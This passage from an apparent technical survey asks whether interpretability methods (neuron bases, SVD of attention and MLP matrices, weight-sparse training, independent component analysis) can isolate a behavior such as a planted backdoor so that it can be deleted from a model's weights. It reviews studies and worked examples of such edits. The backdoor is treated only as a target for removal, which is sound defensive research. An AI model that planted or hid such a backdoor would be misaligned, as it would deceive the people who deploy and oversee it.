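An engineer deleting a behavior already has the weights and needs to divide them, a problem these theorems don't address. If the earlier layer that adds a backdoor signal to a medical one were a single neuron, tanh(x₁ + x₂), Sussmann's theorem would determine its read direction up to sign, but deleting the neuron would still remove both responses. A behavior may also depend on many neurons, even if each is uniquely determined. How well neurons match behaviors has to be tested empirically, and some evidence is encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and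 colleagues find that neurons describe a language model's features about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

### The optimizer

Training may favor one basis even where the architecture allows rotation. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large language models take values up to 20 times larger than any other. If the stream had no privileged basis, a large feature should be spread over all the coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates had extreme values.

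The main measure was kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when extreme values are more common. The entries of a vector in a random basis should look Gaussian. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but a random rotation brought it down to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues tested the possible causes one at a time. The model's normalization step, LayerNorm, depends slightly on the coordinates, but replacing it with RMSNorm did not remove the extreme values. Rounding errors also depend on the coordinates, but rotating the trained model barely changed its performance. Next they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, and it performed as well as the original. The extreme values disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers computed in. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values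 almost disappeared there too.

This left Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, as the most likely cause. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. If the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step has equal size in both coordinates, so it lies along (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies on one axis, the step follows the gradient. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies the whole gradient by one number, takes the same step in either case. Elhage and colleagues attributed the privileged basis to Adam only tentatively, but a follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model with 12 million parameters using SGD and found no privileged basis in its stream.

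The coordinates of the residual stream are privileged in models trained with Adam, but this is weak evidence that they are units of behavior. The models with added rotations had no extreme values in the stream and performed just as well, which suggests that the alignment with these coordinates is a side effect of the optimizer.

### Weight decay and noise

Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, can also differ between weights that compute the same function. For a component uvᵀ with both vectors of length one, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Doubling u and halving v leaves the component unchanged but raises the sum to 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. For a product ABᵀ, weight decay therefore favors factors of balanced size, which narrows the choice of R from any invertible matrix to a rotation. It can't narrow the choice further, because rotating the factors doesn't change the sum of their squared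 entries.

Random noise during training has an effect as well. In October 2026, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, studied it in a network simple enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x.

The identity matrices I are skip connections, which pass the input unchanged. The network learns to return its input, but the training targets contain random noise. One solution is W₁ = W₂ = 0. More generally, I + W₁ can be any invertible matrix A, as long as I + W₂ is its inverse. All these solutions have the same average error.

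SGD nevertheless ends up at particular perfect solutions. It updates the weights after each small batch of examples, and because of the noise, a batch has a nonzero gradient even at a perfect solution. To a good approximation, SGD with step size η minimizes the average error plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. In one dimension, where A is a number a, the average squared gradient at a perfect solution is 4(a² + 1/a²), which is smallest at a = 1 and a = −1. In the experiments, SGD quickly reached a perfect solution and then drifted slowly along the curve of perfect solutions to one of these two points.

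With more dimensions and isotropic noise (equally strong in every direction), the extra term is smallest when A is orthogonal, and it is equally small for every rotation or reflection. Sixteen training runs in 16 dimensions ended close to orthogonal matrices, as predicted. When Arditi and colleagues added weight decay, the runs ended close to A = I, the solution with zero weights. Weight decay can single out one orthogonal matrix here because it penalizes W₁ = A − I, the difference between A and the identity. The skip connection makes the identity a fixed reference point, which an ordinary product ABᵀ lacks.

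Unequal noise is more troubling because SVD of A would find distinct singular values and the same read directions in every run, even though the network computes the identity function, which treats all directions alike. The singular values follow the fourth root of the noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the variance of another gets twice the singular value. The read directions line up with the directions of the noise, so they come entirely from errors in the training targets. Weight decay pulls the singular values only part of the way towards 1. In deeper networks, only the first and last layers show this pattern.

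How the weights are parameterized also matters. When Arditi and colleagues replaced each W with a product of two trainable matrices, the products shrank to zero even without weight decay. The theory covers only small linear networks and plain SGD with a constant step size, so it can't predict what a language model trained with Adam will do. But it shows that a stable, reproducible basis can reflect the training procedure rather than the learned function.

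The data can also make neurons interchangeable when the architecture seems to distinguish them. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study when the same neuron learns the same feature in independent training runs. Removing some neurons' connections to certain inputs may not ensure this. Suppose the second input is always a tenth of the first. A neuron with no connection to the first input can put ten times the weight on the second, so on the actual data it can still do what any other neuron does. Weight decay may then determine which neuron learns the feature, since it penalizes the larger weight more. The conclusion of a theorem that assumes agreement on a whole region of inputs may therefore be too strong for the inputs a network actually receives.

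### Building the basis in

Another approach is to train a network whose weights can be read directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity makes the choice of basis matter, because rotating a matrix of mostly zeros usually fills it with nonzero numbers.

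Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of nodes, such as neurons, and the connections between them) that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits with the same task performance in ordinary (dense) models that predicted code about equally well. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on its task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the task uses only nine of them, so deleting those parts could well affect other behaviors.

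The circuits may also be partly a product of the search. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But when Drori ran the search on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, it found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95 percent accurate. On a task that involved choosing between "him" and "her", many circuits failed on a type of sentence that the full model usually got right. Drori concludes that the search method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

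Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid searching for circuits and test one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those places. Then they restore the weight only where the rule applies. To pass, this must undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else must undo at most 25 percent. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text. In their July 2026 paper, they summarize the result as 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights having a single short description. The rates depend on how strict the test is:

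| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. They vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stays the same. The gap between sparse and dense models is widest under the strictest test, which eliminates almost all of the dense models' apparent successes.

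This test is more directly about deletion than an ordinary description is, because a weight passes only if removing it does most of its damage in the places the rule describes. It also reveals parts smaller than a neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights include separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits. However, the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most behaviors involve more than one weight.

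Sparse training also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues expect such models will probably never match the most capable ones, and have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. For the dense models now in use, though, the raw weights are a poor basis, and any better one has to be found by analyzing the model after training.

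## When singular vectors match the features a model uses

SVD is the easiest such analysis to run because it needs only the weights. In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and found that many singular vectors looked meaningful. They interpreted each vector using the matrix that produces GPT-2's final predictions, which converts any vector in the residual stream into a score for every token (word or word fragment) in the vocabulary. One vector's highest-scoring tokens were related to fire, and another's to ice. In the later layers of a medium-sized GPT-2, they judged 70 to 80 percent of the top 50 vectors to be highly interpretable. Random matrices produced no meaningful token lists.

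The strongest component was often an exception, because its list tended to contain only very common tokens. Davis Brown found something similar in an image-recognition network, where the top singular direction tended to respond to the texture of fur or hair, which many kinds of animal share.

Millidge and Black also deleted components. On a prompt that strongly suggested the word "fire", deleting the fire component lowered the probability of "fire" much more than deleting other components did, and deleting the ice component raised it. But a deletion in one head or layer rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because the relevant processing is spread across many parts of the network.

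A list of related words makes a component interpretable, but the network might still use other directions. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when an attention head's singular vectors should match the features the head responds to.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody has an independent list of a language model's features, so Franco and colleagues built a small model whose features they could observe directly. Each feature has its own vector. A token contains a random selection of features at random strengths, and the model represents it by the weighted sum of their vectors. One part of the model, an autoencoder, has to recover the strengths from this sum, which is harder when the vectors overlap. The other part is an attention head that compares a query token r with several key tokens s. If Ω is the product of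 the head's query and key matrices, the score for a pair of tokens is

rᵀ Ω s = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · r)(vₖ · s).

Here Ω produces a score instead of a vector, so each component compares uₖ with the query token and vₖ with the key token. The component contributes to the score only if both dot products are nonzero. The head is trained to attend from a query token to a key token when the query contains one chosen feature and the key contains another. The feature vectors are trained together with the head's weights.

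Without an attention head, 20 features in 10 dimensions settled into ten pairs of opposite directions. Franco and colleagues then added a head that had to detect one feature in the query and a second feature in the key. After training, Ω had a single large singular value. The corresponding singular vectors, u and v, lay along the first and second features, respectively. These two features had also become perpendicular to the other 18, which had moved into the remaining eight dimensions.

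### The alignment theorems

Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the query, and the columns of Y those that can appear in the keys. Suppose that only the pair x₁ and y₁ matters to the head. Ideally, Ω would give this pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0, but this is generally impossible when there are more features than dimensions. The closest fit in the least-squares sense, up to a scale α, is

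Ω* = α (XXᵀ)⁻¹x₁ ((YYᵀ)⁻¹y₁)ᵀ.

Franco and colleagues use the attention pattern of this matrix as the training target and prove that only Ω* minimizes the head's error. The error is lowest only when the head's attention matches the target on essentially every input. Attention depends on the differences between scores, so these must match too. Since the queries and the differences between keys vary in every direction, no other Ω can match them all. The target is a single component by construction, so the theorem doesn't explain why a head would use one component for one pair. It shows that training would find this component, which SVD would then return.

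The component's directions are the features corrected for their overlap with other features. For example, if the columns of X are d₁ and d₂, the two triggers in the earlier two-behavior matrix, then (XXᵀ)⁻¹d₁ = b₁ and (XXᵀ)⁻¹d₂ = b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are the read directions needed to delete the corresponding behaviors.

The two directions coincide when the features are in isotropic position, meaning XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The features are then spread evenly over the space, like the ten opposite pairs or three equal-length vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane. Multiplying by (XXᵀ)⁻¹ only rescales the feature, so the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁.

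For features that are nearly isotropic, the alignment is approximate. With N features of length one in D dimensions, write XXᵀ = (N/D)(I + E_X), and define E_Y in the same way. Let e_X and e_Y be the largest singular values of these two error matrices. An early version of the paper proves that if both are below 1/2, and if τ = 4e_Xe_Y + 2e_X + 2e_Y is below 1, the angle φ between each singular vector and its feature satisfies

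sin φ < τ / (1 − τ).

If both errors are 0.05, the angle is below about 15 degrees. At 0.1 the bound has already grown to 52 degrees.

Features in real models are much less even. Franco and colleagues estimated the error for GPT-2, using the directions of a sparse autoencoder in place of the unknown features, and got values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. These values are too large for the bound to guarantee anything. They therefore gave the toy model features with the same range of unevenness, froze them, and trained only the head. The mean cosine between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75 even near the top of the range.

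A cosine of 0.75 is far better than chance, but it still means an angle of 41 degrees between the singular vector and the feature. Projecting the singular vector out of an activation that contained only the feature would leave 66 percent of the feature's length. Multiplying the singular vector by XXᵀ undoes the correction for overlap and brings the vector much closer to the feature, but this requires an estimate of how all the features are distributed.

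### Several features in one head

When a head responds to several pairs of features, SVD can match them all only if the features are nearly perpendicular, because singular vectors are always perpendicular. Franco and colleagues give a theorem on why training might make the features so. The theorem takes a fixed head with two different singular values and assumes that the first pair of features already lies along the top singular vectors. The second pair, x₂ and y₂, is chosen to minimize the head's attention error plus (λ/2)(y₁ · y₂)², a penalty that represents the autoencoder's difficulty with overlapping features. If the lowest possible attention error can be reached with y₁ and y₂ perpendicular, then they are perpendicular in every solution that minimizes the total.

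This follows because such an arrangement has no penalty and any overlap adds one. The important assumption is that making features perpendicular has no downside for the head. It may have one for the rest of the model, because perpendicular features take up dimensions that other features could have shared. For example, GPT-2 small has 144 heads, each of which can read 64 directions from a residual stream with 768 dimensions. The features used by all these heads can't all be perpendicular to one another, although those of any single head could be.

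In the toy model, the features became perpendicular. Franco and colleagues trained a head to look for 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions, and every pair aligned with its own singular vectors. In a smaller run with four pairs, the first singular vector reached its final position after about 1,500 training steps, by moving to a feature that hardly changed. The second took until about step 4,000, and then its feature shifted abruptly to become perpendicular to the first feature. Across five random seeds, the mean cosines were at least 0.997.

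These runs gave the pairs unequal importance. In the run with 20 pairs, the target scores declined from 26 to 7 in steps of one, and the singular values followed them. For the tests with different seeds, Franco and colleagues chose targets of 24, 21, 18 and 15 to produce clear differences in attention. Neither these runs nor the theorem covers pairs of equal importance. Equal targets could produce equal singular values. SVD could then return any rotation of the pairs, as it can for the identity matrix, even if training had made all the features perpendicular.

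A head can also have more pairs to find than it has dimensions. When Franco and colleagues gave a five-dimensional head six to ten pairs to find, the most important pairs still got their own singular vectors, but the least important ones all shared the last. The head can't distinguish pairs that share a component. Suppose one pair links "question" to "answer" and another links "opening bracket" to "closing bracket". If they share a component, its u responds to questions and opening brackets, and its v to answers and closing brackets, so the head also links questions to closing brackets and opening brackets to answers. Deleting the component removes both intended links along with the accidental ones. To remove only one intended link, an engineer needs a different decomposition, and even that can work only if the head still distinguishes the two pairs.

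### The test in language models

If singular vectors match features in a real model, and if a head attends to a token because of only a few features, then only a few terms of the sum Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · r)(vₖ · s) should be large. Franco and colleagues tested this prediction on sentences in which, for example, Simon and Andrew are working together and Simon gives a basketball to someone. The model should continue with "Andrew". Earlier research had identified the heads involved and the pairs of tokens they link. Since attention depends on differences between scores, Franco and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other key tokens before splitting the result into terms c₁, c₂, and so on. They measured sparsity by

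S = (mean of |cₖ|)² / (mean of cₖ²),

which is 1 if all the terms have the same size and 1/n if only one of n terms is nonzero.

In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public snapshots from across its training, S fell as training progressed. The test covered twelve heads and one prompt, and some heads showed the effect only weakly. As a control, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. S then no longer fell, so a few large singular values can't be the cause.

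The control compares Ω with other matrices that have the same singular values, so it doesn't test whether another decomposition of Ω would be sparser. For any one pair of tokens with a nonzero score, a sparser one always exists, since the component (Ωs)(rᵀΩ) / (rᵀΩs) carries the entire score and the rest of Ω contributes nothing. But that decomposition is built from those two tokens. SVD doesn't use any tokens, so its sparsity is evidence that the head's singular vectors are related to what the head reads.

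Franco and colleagues also counted how many terms it takes to reach the full score. The count was typically one to four in Pythia, and it was small for most heads in GPT-2, which they tested on 128 prompts. This count can make a head look simpler than it is, because terms can be negative. If the terms are 10, 1 and −6, the full score is 5 and the first term alone exceeds it, but deleting the third term would more than double the score.

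The largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. A singular value gives a component's strength for inputs of a fixed length along its directions, but real tokens may contain a lot of some directions and little of others. A component with σ = 10 contributes only 0.1 if both tokens have a dot product of 0.1 with its directions, while a component with σ = 1 contributes 6 if the dot products are 2 and 3. A singular value's size is therefore a poor guide to what to delete. Truncated SVD, the standard method of compression, can discard components that a head relies on, and a search for unwanted behavior that covers only the strongest components can miss the one responsible.

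### Choosing components by their effect

An alternative is to use the model's predictions to determine which components matter. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) applied SVD to the attention matrices of GPT-2 small and to the matrices of its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layers of neurons between attention layers. They gave each component a mask value between 0 and 1. Without changing the weights, they trained the masks to keep the model's predictions on a given task close to the original while setting as many masks as possible to zero. The three tasks were choosing the right name (as in the example with Simon and Andrew), continuing with a larger number, and choosing between "he" and "she".

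| Task | Components dropped | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Larger numbers | 95.2% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original ones, with 0 for identical predictions. A small share of the components was enough to preserve most of the behavior on names and pronouns. The result on numbers is weaker because exact match was low, though many different numbers can be correct there. Learning which components to select gave a much lower KL divergence than using the same method with the largest components or random ones, which is further evidence against selecting by size.

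For most of the matrices, a mask of zero replaced a component's contribution with the one from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, rather than deleting it. The accuracies therefore don't predict what would happen if more than 90 percent of the singular values were set to zero. The masks also selected only among singular components, so the experiment can't show whether a different basis would have needed fewer components. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as the model's subroutines.

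They also looked inside one head that earlier research had linked to the task with names. Its seventh singular direction had an average response of +3.5 to names and −4.4 to action words such as "gave". The 28th responded to names, and more strongly at their first mention. The first direction, which is the head's strongest component, responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any other token, whatever the task, so deleting it would remove something that has little to do with names. Other heads had similar directions.

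### Singular vectors of MLP layers

Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, treat each singular component of an MLP matrix as a unit and measure its direct contribution to the prediction. On GPT-2 models of several sizes, this identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a sparse autoencoder or a similar model. That speed is useful, but it is not evidence that a component is a unit of a behavior. The theorems of Franco and colleagues don't establish this either, because they concern the scores of attention heads rather than MLP matrices.

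In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) argue that SVD of a whole matrix misses much of what a layer writes. They divided the columns of each matrix in Google's language model Gemma-2-2B into blocks of up to 512 and applied SVD to each block. Then they measured the average share of the layer's output that lay along each write direction, minus the share for a random direction. In layer 18, this difference was 0.383 for the attention output with blocks and 0.102 with the whole matrix. For the MLP output, the corresponding values were 0.172 and 0.016.

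But the comparison favors blocks. At the default settings, each method supplies eight directions for the attention output. The directions from the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares can add up to at most 1 and average at most 0.125. An average of 0.102 means they captured about 82 percent of the output together. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted several times. In an MLP, the blocks are also arbitrary, because the neurons can come in any order.

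### Deleting singular components from an image model

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) deleted selected components and compared the result with random deletions. They studied CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space and can classify an image by finding the closest caption. For each attention head in the last four layers of its image encoder, they applied SVD to the product of the value and output matrices, which gave 4,096 components in total. An algorithm described each component's write direction with a few concepts from a large dictionary, such as "pink red" and "red telephone". According to the supplement, a language model then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each description related to backgrounds or locations, and the researchers set the singular value to zero for every component rated 3 or more.

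The test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background can mislead a classifier because it doesn't match the bird's habitat.

| Edit | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Delete random components | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Delete whole heads related to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Delete components related to backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

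The random deletions removed the same number of components, so the improvement depends on which ones the edit removes. But most of the improvement doesn't require splitting the heads, since deleting whole heads worked almost as well. The test also can't detect all the off-target effects. Backgrounds are a nuisance when the model classifies birds, but a user might also want it to recognize beaches and forests.

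The same approach was much less successful at removing unsafe content. Gentile and colleagues set components strongly related to violence, nudity and similar subjects to zero, and reversed moderately related ones by setting their singular values to −1. They searched a mixed collection with unsafe queries and counted how often the corresponding safe item was among the top ten results. The rate rose from 29.3 to 29.5 percent for text queries and from 38.9 to 40.4 percent for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained to avoid unsafe content, reached 46.3 and 62.3 percent, although it started from a different version of CLIP. In a third experiment, strengthening components related to a classification task and weakening the others raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points on three sets of images. A component whose description fits a behavior can therefore have little effect on it.

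### Computations spread over several heads

One possible reason is that other components perform the same function. SVD decomposes one matrix at a time, so it can't show which components in different heads belong together. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, used singular vectors to find the signals that cause heads to attend to particular tokens, and found surprising coordination across heads. Some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads. If each of these heads can respond to the same signal, deleting the component in one of them leaves the others working, much as Millidge and Black found.

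An engineer can at least find the other copies by looking for matching vectors. A feature is harder to find if several heads each compute part of it and only their sum is meaningful, because no single head's SVD then contains it. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists the extent of such superposition across a layer's heads as an open question. An engineer would have to decompose those heads jointly, but could not tell from each head's own singular vectors which heads to combine.

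## What statistical independence can identify

SVD mixes the two behaviors in the earlier example because it requires perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis drops that requirement and assumes instead that the strengths of the behaviors vary independently from one input to the next.

### Whitening

Linear ICA assumes that every data vector has the form

x = D s = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ,

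where D is a fixed invertible matrix with columns d₁ to dₙ. The strengths s₁ to sₙ, called sources, are independent random numbers that change from one vector to the next. We observe many vectors x, but neither D nor s. We can assume that each source has an average of zero and a variance of one, since the scale of a source is arbitrary.

The covariance matrix of x is then DDᵀ, which determines D only up to a rotation, as in factor analysis. Whitening multiplies the data by a matrix K, computed from the covariances, so that the coordinates of z = Kx are uncorrelated and have variance one. The covariance matrix of z, KD(KD)ᵀ, is therefore the identity, so KD must be a rotation or reflection. In n dimensions, this leaves n(n − 1)/2 unknown angles instead of n² unknown entries, which is a single angle when n = 2.

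PCA can't find that angle, because the whitened data have the same variance in every direction.

### Why the sources must not be Gaussian

ICA finds the rotation by looking at the shape of the distribution. One measure of shape is excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so that a Gaussian has a value of zero. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, proves that if we project independent sources of variance one onto a direction w of length one, the result has an excess kurtosis of w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + …, where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i. For two sources with the same κ and a direction at an angle θ from the first source's axis, this is

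κ (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is κ on the two true axes and κ/2 halfway between them. It falls from 3 to 1.5 for sources with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and rises from −1.2 to −0.6 for sources spread evenly over an interval. We can therefore find the sources by turning the axes until the excess kurtosis is as far from zero as possible. This agrees with the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian. If κ = 0, as for Gaussian sources, the excess kurtosis is zero at every angle.

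Rare behaviors should be easy to find in this way. Forré considers a source that takes the values a and −a with probability p each and is otherwise zero. Its excess kurtosis is (1 − 6p)/(2p), which is 97 for a behavior active on 1 percent of inputs. For a behavior active on a third of inputs, it is zero, the same as for a Gaussian, even though a source with three possible values is not Gaussian. Kurtosis can't distinguish the two in that case, but other measures of shape may.

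In 1994 Pierre Comon showed that if at most one source is Gaussian, the data determine D up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. His theorem rests on a result from the 1950s. Darmois and Skitovich proved that if two weighted sums of the same independent sources are independent of each other, then every source that appears in both sums is Gaussian.

To see why Comon's theorem follows, suppose that another matrix D′ also explains the data, with independent sources s′. Then s′ = Ms, where M = D′⁻¹D, so the entries of s′ are independent weighted sums of the original sources. If a column of M has two nonzero entries, the corresponding source appears in two of these sums and must be Gaussian. At most one source is Gaussian, so at most one column has more than one nonzero entry. M is also a rotation or reflection, because both sets of sources are uncorrelated with variance one. Its columns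 are therefore perpendicular, so the remaining column must also have only one nonzero entry. M can therefore only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a different proof, for sources with smooth densities, that brings out a similarity to SVD. Let q₁ to qₙ be the columns of the rotation KD, and let pᵢ be the density of source i. The matrix of second derivatives of the data's log density at a point z is

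Σᵢ (log pᵢ)″(qᵢ · z) qᵢqᵢᵀ,

and its eigenvectors are the directions we want. If every source is Gaussian, all the second derivatives are −1 and the matrix is −I, which has no preferred axes. Otherwise the second derivatives change from point to point, and at some z they all differ, which makes the eigenvectors unique. SVD also needs unequal numbers, but there they are the strengths of the components. ICA can separate two behaviors of exactly the same strength.

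The true axes are still hard to identify when the sources are close to Gaussian. If κ = 0.1, the true axes and the worst ones differ by only 0.05 in excess kurtosis, and with 10,000 samples, chance alone typically moves the measured value by about that much. Added noise is less of a problem in principle, because Forré proves that the columns of D remain identifiable under Gaussian noise of any covariance when none of the sources is Gaussian.

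### ICA on the two behaviors

Suppose the layer in the two-behavior example receives inputs x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂, with independent, non-Gaussian strengths of variance one. The covariance matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). PCA gives the directions (0.447, −0.894) and (0.894, 0.447), with variances of 2.5 and 0.625. These are the read directions from the SVD of W, in reverse order. They match because W turns d₁ into (1, 0) and d₂ into (0, 1), so WD = I. The covariance matrix DDᵀ is therefore the inverse of WᵀW and has the same eigenvectors.

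PCA and SVD thus agree here, but both are wrong. The PCA directions are proportional to d₁ − d₂ and d₁ + d₂, and after whitening, the data's coordinates along them are (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. These directions are 45 degrees from the true axes, and the excess kurtosis along them is only half as large as along the true axes. ICA rotates them back and recovers s₁ and s₂.

ICA returns d₁ and d₂ as the columns of D. The matrix that undoes the mixing, D⁻¹, has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are b₁ and b₂. A correct deletion needs both sets of directions. For any weight matrix W and any D that ICA returns,

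W = (Wd₁)b₁ᵀ + (Wd₂)b₂ᵀ + …,

where the b's are the rows of D⁻¹. To delete behavior 1, we subtract (Wd₁)b₁ᵀ, which in the example is a₁b₁ᵀ, the edit that worked perfectly. The unknown scale doesn't matter, because doubling d₁ halves b₁. But someone who took d₁ for the read direction would repeat the mistake of the projection edit.

### Behaviors that occur together

Training examples often teach several behaviors at once, and then ICA may identify the wrong parts. Suppose behavior 1 is a backdoor and behavior 2 is a formal tone. Every prompt with the trigger also calls for a formal tone, but some other prompts call for a formal tone alone. We can write s₁ = u and s₂ = u + v, where u and v are independent, so the inputs are

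x = u(d₁ + d₂) + v d₂.

This has the form Comon's theorem requires, so ICA correctly finds two independent sources, u and v. The source u has direction d₁ + d₂ and read direction b₁, while v has direction d₂ and read direction b₂ − b₁. Deleting the component for u subtracts (a₁ + a₂)b₁ᵀ from the weights.

| Input | Output we want | Output after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and formal prompt, d₁ + d₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
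| Formal prompt alone, d₂ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Trigger alone, d₁ | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |

The backdoor is gone, but the formal tone is also gone whenever the trigger is present. The component has the right read direction but the wrong write direction, which is the opposite of the projection's error. No check on the recovered sources would reveal this problem, because u and v are independent. They describe which behaviors the examples combine, but the layer has a separate component for each behavior.

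In other cases, no independent sources exist. ICA still returns an answer, and after whitening its scores are always uncorrelated. If the true strengths of two behaviors have a correlation of 0.6, the scores for at least one of them must be wrong.

### Changing the conditions

Data collected under more than one condition can help. Suppose that in one set of prompts both strengths have a variance of one. A researcher then collects a second set in which the trigger varies more, so that s₁ has a variance of 4 while s₂ is unchanged. If C and C′ are the two covariance matrices, then

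C′C⁻¹ = D diag(4, 1) D⁻¹,

where diag(4, 1) is the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. The eigenvectors of this product are d₁ and d₂. The sources can even be Gaussian, as long as their variances change by different factors. An intervention can also break up behaviors that occur together. If the researcher adds the trigger to prompts chosen at random, it no longer predicts a formal tone.

When the mixing is nonlinear, so that x = f(s) for an unknown smooth, invertible function f, independence tells us very little about the sources, and we need extra information to identify them. Darmois showed this in 1952, as did Hyvärinen and Pajunen in 1999. It matters when a behavior's strength is not a linear function of the activation. For example, given people's heights and weights, we can replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is spread evenly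 from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. We could equally keep weight and replace height with a percentile, or start from any smooth combination of the two. Each choice gives a different pair of independent sources that explains the data perfectly.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how an auxiliary variable can restore identifiability. This is any observed label that changes the distributions of the sources, such as the time, the type of text or the intervention that a researcher made. Suppose the log density of source i under condition τ is hᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_τᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant. Only the number λ_τᵢ depends on the condition. Subtracting the log density of the data under condition 0 cancels both hᵢ and the effect of f on the density, and leaves

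Σᵢ (λ_τᵢ − λ₀ᵢ) qᵢ(sᵢ),

again up to a constant. If there are more conditions than dimensions and they differ enough, these equations determine the functions qᵢ(sᵢ) up to a linear mixture, which linear ICA can undo. In the simplest models qᵢ is the square, so the sign of each source is lost. For GPT-2 small, with activations of 768 dimensions, the argument needs at least 769 sufficiently different conditions. A related model even allows dependent sources, provided that the dependence stays the same while the conditions change.

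### Sparse mixing

Another way to replace the missing information is to assume that each source affects only some of the observed coordinates. As with sparse weights, a rotation usually fills in the zeros, so we can look for the D with the fewest nonzero entries among those that give the right covariance matrix. Ng, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity*, prove that this recovers D under three conditions, even if every source is Gaussian. The sets of coordinates affected by any two sources must differ by more than one coordinate, some reordering of D's rows and columns must make it lower triangular, and the nonzero entries must not cancel by coincidence.

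The two-behavior example fails the first condition. The source s₁ affects both coordinates and s₂ affects only the second, so the sets of coordinates they affect differ by only one coordinate. Another matrix with three nonzero entries gives the same covariances, so no method based only on covariances and sparsity can choose between the two matrices. Ng and colleagues prove that the condition is necessary for any such method.

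Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, extend the idea to nonlinear mixtures without any auxiliary variable. Their main condition is that for every source, there is a set of observed coordinates that all depend on that source and share no other. The result also requires further technical conditions and an estimated mixing at least as sparse as the true one.

These theorems need coordinates that mean something, which is plausible for neurons but less so for the residual stream.

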